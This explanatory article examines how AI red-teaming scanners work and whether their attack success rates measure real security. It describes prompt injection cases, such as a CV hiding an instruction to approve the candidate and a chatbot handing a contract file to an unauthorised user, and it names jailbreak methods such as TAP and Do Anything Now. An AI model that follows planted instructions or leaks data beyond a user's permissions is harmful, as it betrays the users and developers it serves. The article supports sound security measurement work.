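# Do commercial prompt vulnerability scanners measure real security?

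## What prompt vulnerability scanners do

A prompt vulnerability scanner is software that automatically sends attacks to an AI system, judges the responses and reports a result, usually the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Companies run scanners on systems that rely on large language models, including chatbots, document assistants and agents, which can take actions such as sending email. The attacks are mostly text, and an attacker only needs a way to write something the model will read, without breaking into the company's servers.

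*Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) describes a common situation that leads to a scan. A team has just released an internal chatbot that works well, and the security department asks whether anyone has tried to make it break its rules. Suppose the team runs a scanner and the report shows that 3% of attacks succeeded. To judge whether the chatbot is safe to deploy, the team also needs to know which attacks the tool sent, how often it repeated them, what it counted as a success, and how much harder a real attacker would try.

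### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Scanners test for many kinds of failure, but two matter most here. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do what its developer has forbidden, such as explaining how to commit a crime. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in what an AI system reads so that the system follows the attacker instead of its user or developer. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks usually produce content that is harmful to the public, while prompt injections harm particular users, for instance by leaking their private data or deleting their files.

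An injection is direct when the attacker types it into the system, and indirect when an attacker without access to the system leaves it somewhere the system will later read it. David C gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter's system uses a model to score whether each CV meets the job requirements, and one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model reads that line along with the rest of the CV and may follow it.

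The weakness arises because a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any attached document as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and predicts the next token. SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary web form, looks similar. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never executes the data. But inside a language model, as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prioritise some instructions, or mark which parts of a prompt are data. Both measures make an attack less likely to work, but neither creates a firm boundary, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully remove the problem.

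Language models have no boundary between instructions and data that a scanner could inspect, which limits what any test can establish. A tool that inspects database code can look for queries without parameters, but a prompt scanner has to try some of the endless ways of wording an attack and count how many work.

### One test from start to finish

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compares four scanners that share a basic design. Each scanner takes prompts from an attack source and sends them to the target, which is the model or application under test. It passes each response to a judge, which is the rule, model or person that decides whether the attack succeeded. The scanner compiles the judge's decisions into a report.

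A small demonstration from February 2026 shows the steps. For NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, the security consultant Tanguy Snoeck built a chatbot with a deliberate flaw and ran the scanner Promptfoo against it. (Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.) The chatbot had tools to look up the weather, fetch a company document and send an email, all of which returned dummy data. An administrator was allowed to use every tool, and an ordinary test user was allowed to use only the weather lookup. The application put a note about the user's role before each message and relied on the model, not program code, to enforce this rule.

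In one test, an attacker model wrote a plausible office request in which the test user asked for a spreadsheet of contract prices. Promptfoo sent it to the chatbot, which replied with what it said were the file's contents. A judge model marked the test as failed, on the grounds that the chatbot had done something this user had no authority to request. Promptfoo combined the judge's labels and reported a pass rate of 93.33%. Snoeck then read the responses, found one successful attack that the judge had missed, and corrected the figure to 86.66%. Those percentages fit a run of fifteen tests, in which one label changes the result by almost seven points.

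### How scanners differ

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) counts three open-source tools among the most widely adopted: garak from NVIDIA, PyRIT from Microsoft, and Promptfoo. OpenAI's *Red teaming* guide recommends Promptfoo alongside OpenAI's own managed service. The three tools share the design that Brokman and colleagues describe, but the percentages they report can come from very different tests.

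Scanners differ in where they get their attacks. Fixed attacks are written before the test and do not change in response to the target. garak was built around a library of them, mostly from published research. Promptfoo has a model write attacks for the application being tested, so a personnel chatbot, for example, gets requests for other people's salaries. *Promptfoo vs Garak*, by Promptfoo co-founder Webster, presents this as the main difference between the two tools, but its account of garak is now out of date. *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, NVIDIA's project page for version 0.18.0, lists more than 190 probes (garak's term for sets of attacks aimed at one kind of weakness) and describes them as a mixture of static, dynamic and adaptive. One of the newer probes targets agents. An attacker model studies each of the agent's tools, tries an attack, reads the response and writes an improved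 version, with a default limit of five attempts per tool. This probe is off by default, so a buyer who sees "scanned with garak" cannot assume that it ran.

A test can also be a single message and reply or a whole conversation. According to Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks*, some multi-turn attacks in PyRIT use an attacker model to write each message based on the last reply, while others send a prewritten sequence. garak's agent probe starts a new conversation for each attempt but draws on all the earlier failures.

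The simplest judges search a response for particular words or patterns. They are fast and always give the same answer to the same text. Model judges assess whether a response meets a written description of failure. They can recognise wordings that a keyword list misses, but their verdicts can vary from run to run. Microsoft's *True/False Scorers* explains that PyRIT offers both kinds. Most of garak's judges are trained classifiers or keyword checks. Promptfoo uses a model by default and lets the user choose a different one. In a multi-turn attack, the verdict also controls whether the test continues. In PyRIT, a "true" verdict ends the attack immediately (Microsoft, 2026), so a wrong one can stop the attack before it reaches its goal, as well as making the count wrong.

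All three scanners can test either a bare model or an application built on one. A bare model can only produce text, while an application adds documents, filters, tools and user permissions. If it has tools, an attacker could at worst do anything that direct access to them would allow. The flaw in Snoeck's chatbot was a missing permission check, which a scan of the underlying model alone would have missed because there would have been no company documents to request. Promptfoo can test an application through its web page, as a user would. Microsoft describes how PyRIT can test for indirect injection by placing text in a storage account, where a second system later reads it.

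The tools also differ in how much work they leave to the user. PyRIT is mainly a set of components for specialists. It reached version 1.0 in July 2026, according to *PyRIT*, an assessment by the consultancy rubinlake. Microsoft also supplies a command that runs ready-made scenarios, and its *PyRIT Scanner* guide includes a family of scenarios named after garak. Even so, the person who sets up a scan makes many of the choices that determine its result.

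A related product, the static audit, checks source code, a tool description or a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) for weaknesses. It does not run the AI system, so it cannot test whether an attack succeeds.

### The attack success rate

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that the judge counts as successful. If J is 1 when the judge calls an attempt a success and 0 when it does not, then for N attempts

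ASR = (1/N) × (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N).

An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by a total, so three successes in a hundred attempts give 3%, but researchers differ in what they count in the total. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name suggests a share of attacks, whereas researchers often report a share of goals. A goal is something the attacker wants, such as one forbidden answer. A tester may make dozens of attempts at a goal and record a success if any of them works.

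garak can report both versions. It asks for five replies to each prompt by default, and its basic rate pools all the replies. In garak's *Reporting* guide the developers write that this pooled rate "understates real risk", because an attacker needs the target to fail only once and can keep trying. They therefore added a measure called hit@k, the share of prompts for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

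If a scan sends 200 prompts, collects five replies to each, and finds 30 successes among the 1,000 replies, the pooled rate is 3%. Hit@5, the share of prompts that succeed at least once in five tries, would also be 3% if six prompts worked every time, but 15% if thirty prompts worked once each. garak also prints a confidence interval beside the pooled rate, which here would run from about 2% to 4% if the replies were independent. The interval reflects chance variation in the attacks garak sent and doesn't account for attacks missing from its library.

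Other choices also affect the attack success rate. Palo Alto Networks, which sells a commercial scanner, excludes attacks that end in an error from the calculation, according to its *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report*. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* advises users to describe their application as fully as possible, because a better description produces better attacks and a higher success rate. Two teams could scan the same chatbot with the same tool and get different rates because one wrote a more detailed description.

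A reader needs a threat model to interpret a rate. The threat model specifies who attacks, with what access, knowledge and number of tries, and what counts as harm. Chouldechova and colleagues write it as three components, (s, D, C). The first, s, is the true criterion for success, which the judge can only approximate. D is the range of goals the attacker might have and the likelihood of each. C covers the conditions, including the attacker's resources and information. In the recruitment example, an applicant who can submit one CV and never sees the score works under much tighter conditions than someone who can open an account on a public chatbot and try all week. A 3% attack success rate could be tolerable for the applicant but too high for the chatbot user.

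Attackers also differ in their access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish those who know a model's internal parameters, those who see the probabilities it assigns to its outputs, and those who see only the finished text. They also insist on testing with adaptive attackers, who study the target's responses or defences and change the attack accordingly. Some scanners do this in a limited way. According to its *Architecture* page, Promptfoo writes follow-up attacks based on earlier responses until one succeeds or it reaches a maximum number of attempts. Nasr and colleagues mean a stronger attacker, who designs the attack around the particular defence and has a large computing budget.

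### Four things a scan might measure

A buyer could take "3% of attacks succeeded" as evidence for four different claims. The weakest is that the target has a known flaw. The percentage hardly matters for this claim, because one success is enough if a person has confirmed it and the behaviour would do harm in that application. A scan with no successes shows only that those attacks failed on that occasion, not that the target has no flaws.

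Many teams care more about change since the last version. Webster describes developers who run a small set of tests on every proposed code change and a full scan each night. *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026) shows how to use PyRIT results to decide whether a release can ship. A rise from 3% to 6% is informative if only the target has changed, but often other things have changed too. *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, a guide to garak's single-number summary score, warns that no garak score is stable over time and that a newer version of the tool will most likely give the same target a worse score. It allows comparisons only within one version and configuration. Results also vary more when a tool has a model write new attacks for each run.

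The scanner garak also compares a target's pass rate with the average for a reference group of recent models and expresses the gap in standard deviations. garak's *Calibration* page warns that a target with a poor pass rate can still earn an excellent relative score if the other models also did badly. garak's *FAQ* answers "No" when asked whether the results are scientifically valid, and adds that scores from different probes cannot be meaningfully compared.

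The remaining claim, that the target would resist a determined attacker, is the hardest to support with a scan. It is also usually what people want to know when they ask whether a system is safe to deploy. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged against the strongest possible attacker, who adapts to it and faces no artificial limit on computing power. Such an attacker can reuse any of the 3% of attacks that worked, or write one the scanner never sent.

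## What vendors sell, claim and publish

A company that wants to scan its chatbot can download a free tool or pay for a managed service. *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026*, a buyer's guide published by Agent Security Index on 9 November 2026, compares ten open-source products and six commercial ones. With an open-source tool, the company's own staff install it, choose the tests and read the results. A commercial platform does much of that work for them and can test continuously. Five of the six commercial vendors do not publish their prices. The sixth, Enkrypt AI, has a free plan and paid plans at $149 and $1,499 a month.

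Promptfoo is the most popular of the open-source tools, with about 27,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like. garak has about 10,000. Tencent's A.I.G has about 7,400 and also searches the software around an agent for known flaws. Four of the five most popular tools belong to OpenAI, NVIDIA, Tencent and Microsoft, which all develop AI models. Some of the smaller projects look neglected. As of November, promptmap's code had last changed the previous December and FuzzyAI's in February, so any attacks stored in them were at least nine months old.

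The guide's editors took their facts from the makers' own documents and had not yet tested any of the tools in a lab. A buyer can use the guide to compare licences and release dates, but not to learn which tool finds the most flaws.

### Larger companies buy the testers

Between September 2025 and November 2026, five larger companies announced they were buying firms that test AI systems. Check Point (2025) agreed to buy Lakera. Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* gives the price as an estimate. Zscaler (2025) bought SPLX, and OpenAI (2026) agreed to buy Promptfoo. Anaconda (2026), which distributes software for the Python programming language, bought Enkrypt AI. In November 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode. CrowdStrike did not disclose the price, but Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, cites a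 Wall Street Journal report that put it at $95 million.

| Tester | Buyer | Announcement | Status in November 2026 | What else the buyer sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera | Check Point | 16 September 2025 | Part of Check Point | Filters that block attacks on running AI systems |
| SPLX | Zscaler | 3 November 2025 | Part of Zscaler | Filters and protection against data leaks |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 9 March 2026 | Part of OpenAI | AI models, and Frontier, a platform for building agents |
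| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | 4 August 2026 | Part of Anaconda | A platform for building and running AI applications |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | 2 November 2026 | Not yet complete | Monitoring, filters and a stop switch for agents |

The buyers are adding tests to products that companies already use to build or protect AI systems. CrowdStrike (2025), for example, announced its purchase of Pangea, which protects the prompts going into AI systems. By 20 November 2026, Agent Security Index (2026) listed 102 products for securing AI agents, 28 of which belonged to a larger company.

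### Selling both the test and the remedy

A company that sells a model and also owns a test for it gains when its own model scores well. OpenAI is now in that position with Promptfoo, which customers use to test both OpenAI's models and its competitors'. A company that sells defences gains from a poor score on the first scan and a better one on the next, because the customer then has a reason to buy its filter and keep paying for it.

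The second score can mislead even when everyone is honest. Lakera runs Gandalf, a public game in which players try to trick an AI system, and Check Point says the game has produced more than 80 million attack patterns. Lakera uses these patterns to improve its defences. If it also drew its test attacks from them, its filter would do better in the test than against new attacks.

*LLM Vulnerability scanner and guardrails*, an entry in the OECD's online catalogue of AI tools, describes a product that automatically scans a model for weaknesses and generates rules from the results. Its guardrails (filters on what enters or leaves the model) then apply those rules. A second scan with the same attacks would mainly test the rules on the cases that produced them. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, says it has not vetted or endorsed the tools in the catalogue.

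There is still a practical case for buying a scanner and a filter from one company. A team that finds a flaw wants to fix it, and a vendor that sees many attacks can use them to improve its filter. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, say they will build Promptfoo's technology into OpenAI's models and infrastructure so that teams catch flaws earlier. They also promise to keep the tool open source and keep supporting other companies' models. Open code gives some protection against favouritism because competitors can read and rerun the tests. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, a market-research note, argues that companies using several vendors' models will often want a tester with no apparent reason to favour one of them.

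A buyer who avoids the big companies may still face the same conflict. Adversa AI and Gray Swan have no parent company, but both sell protection for running systems in addition to their tests. Mindgard is the only one of the six commercial vendors that Agent Security Index lists with neither an outside owner nor a defence product.

### What the product pages promise

Vendors make versions of all four claims from the opening section, which concern a known flaw, change since the last version, comparison with other models, and resistance to a determined attacker.

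Vendors most often promise to find flaws, which is also the easiest promise to keep because one confirmed flaw fulfils it. In its guide to red teaming, OpenAI says only that the tests help uncover unsafe or insecure behaviour before deployment. Zscaler says SPLX can run more than 5,000 simulated attacks to find weaknesses. Totals are harder to interpret. Anaconda reports that in two months Enkrypt AI scanned more than 268,000 tools on 25,000 MCP servers, which are programs that connect AI agents to tools and data. It found over 143,000 vulnerabilities in 73% of the servers, or nearly eight for each affected server. Anaconda does not define a vulnerability in the announcement, give an error rate or say how many findings a person confirmed, so the number that an attacker could use might be far smaller.

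OpenAI also plans to give Frontier customers reports that document their tests and track changes over time. Agent Security Index advises buyers to check whether a tool can run on every release instead of once a year. Results can be compared over time only if the attacks and the judge stay the same, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't say whether customers will be able to freeze them.

Some vendors publish comparisons between models. F5, another security company, runs two leaderboards of model security. Cisco and Enkrypt AI each published comparisons of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with American models in January 2025. These comparisons attract press coverage, and a company choosing a model might reasonably consult them.

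None of the five acquisition announcements contains an outright promise that a system that passes the test will withstand a determined attacker, but some of the wording comes close. Check Point describes defences that "stay ahead of emerging AI threats", and Anaconda says that every model, agent and MCP server on its platform "becomes one the enterprise can trust". The product in the OECD catalogue supposedly assesses how well a system could defend itself against new attacks, but the entry includes no test results to support this.

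Check Point says Lakera detects over 98% of attacks and wrongly flags fewer than 0.5% of harmless messages. These figures describe the filter, not the red-teaming product, and Check Point does not say which attacks it used to obtain them. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a service that handles a million legitimate messages a day would block 5,000 of them. A detection rate of 98% would let through 20 of every thousand attacks.

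### What vendors disclose about their tests

Vendors publish the size of their attack collections, but they count different things. SPLX has "5,000+" attack simulations, Enkrypt AI has "300+" risk categories, and the product in the OECD catalogue covers more than 7,700 vulnerabilities. A risk category could contain any number of prompts, so a buyer cannot rank the three products by these numbers.

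A single product's attacks can be counted in several ways. Otto reports that Dreadnode's platform runs more than 100 known attack methods. Agent Security Index lists over 70 attack strategies, 600 transforms and 130 scorers for the same product. A transform changes the form of an attack, for example by translating it, and a scorer judges the result. If every strategy worked with every transform, Dreadnode could advertise 42,000 combinations. None of these totals shows how many attacks would work against a particular chatbot.

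Vendors say much less about judges. Check Point, Zscaler, OpenAI and Anaconda announced their purchases without explaining how their tests decide that an attack has succeeded, how often that decision is wrong or how many tries each attack gets. These announcements are for investors and customers, and a vendor may tell a paying customer more. Outsiders can learn much more about the open-source tools because they can read the attack prompts and the code that judges the replies. They can also read garak's warnings about its own scores. A buyer of a closed product would have to ask for the same information, which would matter more than the number of attacks.

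### Three verdicts on DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, on 20 January 2025. Eleven days later, two vendors published security tests of it. Cisco's *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (2025) presented work by Cisco's security researchers and the University of Pennsylvania. Enkrypt AI (2025) announced its results the same day, with details in its *Red Teaming Report* (2025). Later that year, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin ran garak on R1 and five other models in *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025). Galinkin works for NVIDIA, which makes garak.

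For Cisco's test, the researchers applied an automatic jailbreaking algorithm to 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, SecurityWeek reported. They set the models' temperature to 0, which makes the output as repeatable as possible. According to CISO2CISO, they verified the jailbreaks with automated checks and human oversight.

| Tester | Attacks | Judge | Configuration | Result for R1 |
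|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | An automatic jailbreaking algorithm on 50 HarmBench requests | Automated checks with human oversight | Temperature 0 | 100% success |
| Enkrypt AI | Tests for harmful output, insecure code, toxicity, bias and help with weapons | None named in the key findings | None given in the key findings | 11 times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful output |
| Krishna and colleagues | 35 garak probes in seven groups | garak's own checks; only full compliance counted | Three samples per probe | 34.94% success on average |

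The two tests gave very different results for R1. It was the only model to fail every time in Cisco's test, but in the garak test it had the lowest average attack success rate of the six models, which makes it the most secure of them by that measure.

The choice of comparison models explains part of the contradiction. Cisco's comparison included OpenAI's o1, with an attack success rate of 26%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 36% according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. Krishna and colleagues tested only models whose weights are public. Another model on Cisco's list had a rate of 96%, or 48 of the 50 requests, so R1 was the only model at 100% by a margin of two requests. The gap between R1 and o1, which resisted 37 of the 50, is much too large to be due to chance.

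The attacks also differed in strength. Within the garak test alone, success rates against R1 ranged from 0% for probes requesting malicious web scripts to 81.5% for Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which an automated attacker develops a jailbreak over several steps. The TAP rate is much closer to Cisco's 100% than the overall average is, which suggests that Cisco's use of a jailbreaking algorithm accounts for much of the gap. Fortune (2025) may have obscured this by describing Cisco's attacks as 50 common jailbreak prompts, which sounds like a fixed list.

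The garak average also depends on how many probes each group contains. Seventeen of the 35 probes were versions of "Do Anything Now", an old role-play jailbreak that worked on R1 only 26.2% of the time. TAP counted as a single probe. Weighting the seven groups equally would raise R1's average from 35% to about 47%. It would lower the average for DeepSeek-V3, the company's comparable model without step-by-step reasoning, from 39% to 38%. Krishna and colleagues concluded that R1 was more secure than V3, but equal weighting, which is also reasonable, reverses the order.

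Enkrypt AI's headline results are ratios, which don't show the underlying rates. Its finding that R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful output could mean rates of 11% and 1% or 88% and 8%, a difference that would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to deploy R1. Since R1 cannot have failed more than 100% of the time, o1 must have failed no more than about 9% of the time. Cisco measured 26% for o1. The two companies agreed that R1 was less safe than o1, but Enkrypt AI's test was evidently easier for o1 to pass, or its judge was more lenient. Enkrypt AI also changed the comparison model between results, comparing R1 with o1 on harmful output and insecure code, with GPT-4o on toxicity and with Claude 3 Opus on bias.

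Nobody ran the three judges on the same replies, so the published results cannot show how much of the disagreement came from judging. The garak results also show little sign that NVIDIA's tool favoured NVIDIA. The company's own reasoning model, a version of Meta's Llama, had a success rate of 53.5%, the worst of the three reasoning models that Krishna and colleagues tested.

### The same problem in 2026

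Those models are now old, but scores are still difficult to compare. In 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, and published the results as *Security Stress Test*. The model refused every plain request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but jailbreaks that needed little skill succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases in every field. A scanner that sent only the plain requests would therefore have reported an attack success rate of zero.

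One of the successful jailbreaks was already public. It had been written for the model's predecessor and worked unchanged on V4-Pro. This is a point in favour of scanners with fixed attacks, because a tool whose library included that jailbreak could have found the weakness with little effort on the day of release.

Cisco's 2025 headline gave each model one percentage, but the company has since become more cautious about single scores. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested leading closed models for Cisco with both single messages and longer conversations. The combined results ranked the models differently from either kind of test alone and showed different failures. Conley and Chang conclude that a success rate from single messages may not be enough for decisions about safety and security.

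### Who asks for test results

Companies increasingly want evidence of testing before they buy or deploy an AI agent. In Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026), Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, describes red teaming, compliance monitoring and behavioural testing as conditions businesses set before an agent touches their live systems. He expects vendors who cannot provide them to lose deals. This is one analyst's opinion, but sellers evidently agree, since OpenAI presents Promptfoo's reports as a way to meet growing demands for governance and compliance. The tool is in demand. Webster and D'Angelo say that 130,000 developers use it each month and that teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 rely on it, though these figures don't measure how accurate it is.

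Vendors often connect their findings to public standards. Dreadnode sorts the problems it finds under both the OWASP Top 10 for large language models, a list of common risks from a non-profit software security group, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* sorts its results for R1 the same way. The labels help an auditor see what kind of problem a scanner found. They are not a certification from OWASP or NIST, and neither document sets a maximum attack success rate.

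For developers of the most advanced models, rules in the European Union and California refer instead to safety frameworks, which are company policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must submit a framework to the EU AI Office. California requires large developers to publish theirs and can fine them up to $1 million each time they break it. A developer might use a scanner to carry out part of its framework, but it would still have to provide the framework itself.

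Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, which include open-ended red teaming. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more in practice.

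For a scan to decide a release, a company would first need a measurable limit. Stelling and colleagues want developers to set pairs of thresholds in advance, so that if a model reaches a certain level of danger, its safeguards must reach a matching level of effectiveness. An attack success rate could measure the safeguards. A company might decide, for instance, to sell a model able to help with a serious cyberattack only if jailbreaks succeed less than 1% of the time under stated conditions. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. With a limit that vague, a company could get 3% on a scan and decide afterwards whether that was good enough.

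## What an attack success rate can show in theory

A company can set a sensible limit on its attack success rate only if it knows what the rate estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, which makes PyRIT, use statistics and measurement theory to address this question. Measurement theory deals with how to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as the health of an economy.

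Suppose that in a medical trial, 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors use these figures to estimate survival among future patients in the wider population. But if survival was measured after two years for the new drug and after three for the standard treatment, the comparison would not show which treatment was better, however many patients took part.

### What the rate estimates

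A scan also estimates the attack success probability, α (alpha). This is the chance that an attacker working under the threat model's conditions achieves a goal drawn at random from those the threat model describes, judged by the true criterion for success. A scanner has no direct access to all those goals or to the true criterion, so it substitutes a list of test prompts for the goals and a judge for the criterion.

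Two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The probabilities behind them must be comparable, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and each rate must accurately measure its own probability, which they call measurement validity. Sending more attacks narrows the confidence interval around a rate but does not help meet either condition.

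A poor list of prompts is enough to make an attack success rate invalid. Chu and colleagues, who compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, wrote 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. The models complied with 31% to 52% of them even without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but some of the answers they counted as successes may have been appropriate because the requests were reasonable.

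Comparisons between kinds of harm have a related problem. If a scanner's prompts about crime are easier to recognise as harmful than its prompts about hate speech, a model will score better on crime even if it is equally careful about both. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to setting a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. Comparing kinds of harm would make more sense if the prompts came from real users, because the rates would then show how the model handles each kind of request in practice.

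### Repeated tries

Let p be the chance that a single try succeeds. If p is the same for every try and the tries are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For an attack that works 1% of the time, the chance of success rises quickly with the number of tries:

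| Tries (k) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 392 | 98% |

The last row comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. Huang and colleagues compared their own jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, with an older one, GCG, on one of Meta's Llama 2 models. They reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. It collected eight replies at each of 49 settings, which gave it 392 chances to achieve each goal. GCG took 500 steps to develop an attack for each goal but got only one reply. The two rates therefore estimate different probabilities and do not show that Generation Exploitation is the better method.

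To find out how much the extra tries had helped, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 harmful requests, collecting 49 replies to each request at every setting. At nearly all settings, about 20% of replies were successes. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random, because the added randomness had spread the chance of success over more requests. For example, two requests with chances of 40% and 0% have the same average as two with chances of 20% each. With 49 tries, an attacker would almost certainly succeed with only one request in the first pair but with both in the second.

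Chouldechova and colleagues also tested plain repetition as an attack. They sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, without any jailbreak and with its output set to be very random. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on Llama 2 with about 50 tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that some sophisticated jailbreaks owe much of their apparent strength to the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers who introduce a new jailbreak to show that it beats plain repetition.

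Promptfoo, which makes a scanner, has accepted this criticism. *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* repeats the 392-try example and advises readers to ask how many tries produced any given rate. It also defends rates based on many tries, because real attackers often get more than one. A company can choose k to suit the threat, using one for the job applicant and perhaps thousands for the user of a public chatbot.

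The formula can mislead if p is an average over goals of unequal difficulty. Suppose the average is 1%. If every goal has a 1% chance, an attacker who tries each one 392 times will achieve about 98% of them. If attacks always succeed on one goal in a hundred and never on the others, the same attacker will achieve only 1% of them. A scan that tried each goal once would report about 1% in both cases.

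Real results tend to fall between these extremes. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a report from CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, average success over five malicious tasks rose from 57% on one try to 80% after 25. If every task had a 57% success rate, the formula would predict nearly 100% after 25 tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in jailbreak data covering 159 requests. Each request followed the formula individually, but on most models the average rose more slowly because a few requests were very resistant. The paper describes this slower rise with a power law, in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate is proportional to k^(−b) for some constant b. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the data follow a clean power law, so a company should be wary of using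 one to predict the result of 10,000 tries from a test of 100.

An average success rate is enough to estimate the risk from an attacker who doesn't mind which goal succeeds. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) shows that the simple formula works when every try has a new, randomly chosen goal, because each try then has the same average chance of success. Estimating the risk from an attacker who wants one particular file requires the success rate for that file. The formula also fails for attackers who learn from their mistakes, because their tries are not independent.

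### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss a successful attack or count a failed one as a success. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If each goal gets one try, the attack success rate a scanner will report on average is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

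Suppose that 2% of attacks succeed, and that the judge flags 90% of the successes but also wrongly flags 10% of the failures. Out of every 1,000 attacks, it would on average flag 18 of the 20 successes and 98 of the 980 failures. The reported success rate would then be 11.6%, nearly six times the true rate, and only 18 of the 116 reported successes would be real.

A judge like this also makes improvement hard to see. If the developer halved the true rate to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 11.6% to 10.8%. A target that resisted every attack would still score 10%. When the true rate is high, the reported rate is too low. If 90% of attacks succeeded, the scanner would report 82%.

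A company that knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true probability:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring the judge's two error rates on a sample of replies that people have also labelled. In the example, the correction recovers the true figure, since (0.116 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.02. But when successes are rare, the corrected estimate depends heavily on the measured false positive rate. If the team measured that rate as 9% instead of 10%, it would estimate α at 3.2%, and if it measured 11%, at about 0.8%. The team would need thousands of labelled replies to measure the rate that precisely. When the attack success rate is low, it may be easier to have a person read every reported success and check a sample of the reported failures for successes the judge missed.

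Judge errors can also make two equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each give way to 50% of attacks, with a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. One system scores 46% and the other 60%. Promptfoo spells out error rates that produce this result:

| System | True rate (α) | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
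| A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

The judge makes the same number of mistakes on both systems, but on A it more often misses successful attacks, and on B it more often counts failed attacks as successes. This could happen if B tends to discuss a harmful topic at length before refusing, and the judge mistakes the discussion for compliance. So a vendor that reports only its judge's overall accuracy hasn't shown that its comparisons are fair. The problem also arises in practice. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that two common types of judge erred in opposite directions on the same replies.

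### A scan with no successes

Suppose a scanner makes 300 independent tries, a perfect judge checks them, and none succeeds. The true success rate might still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or just under 1%.

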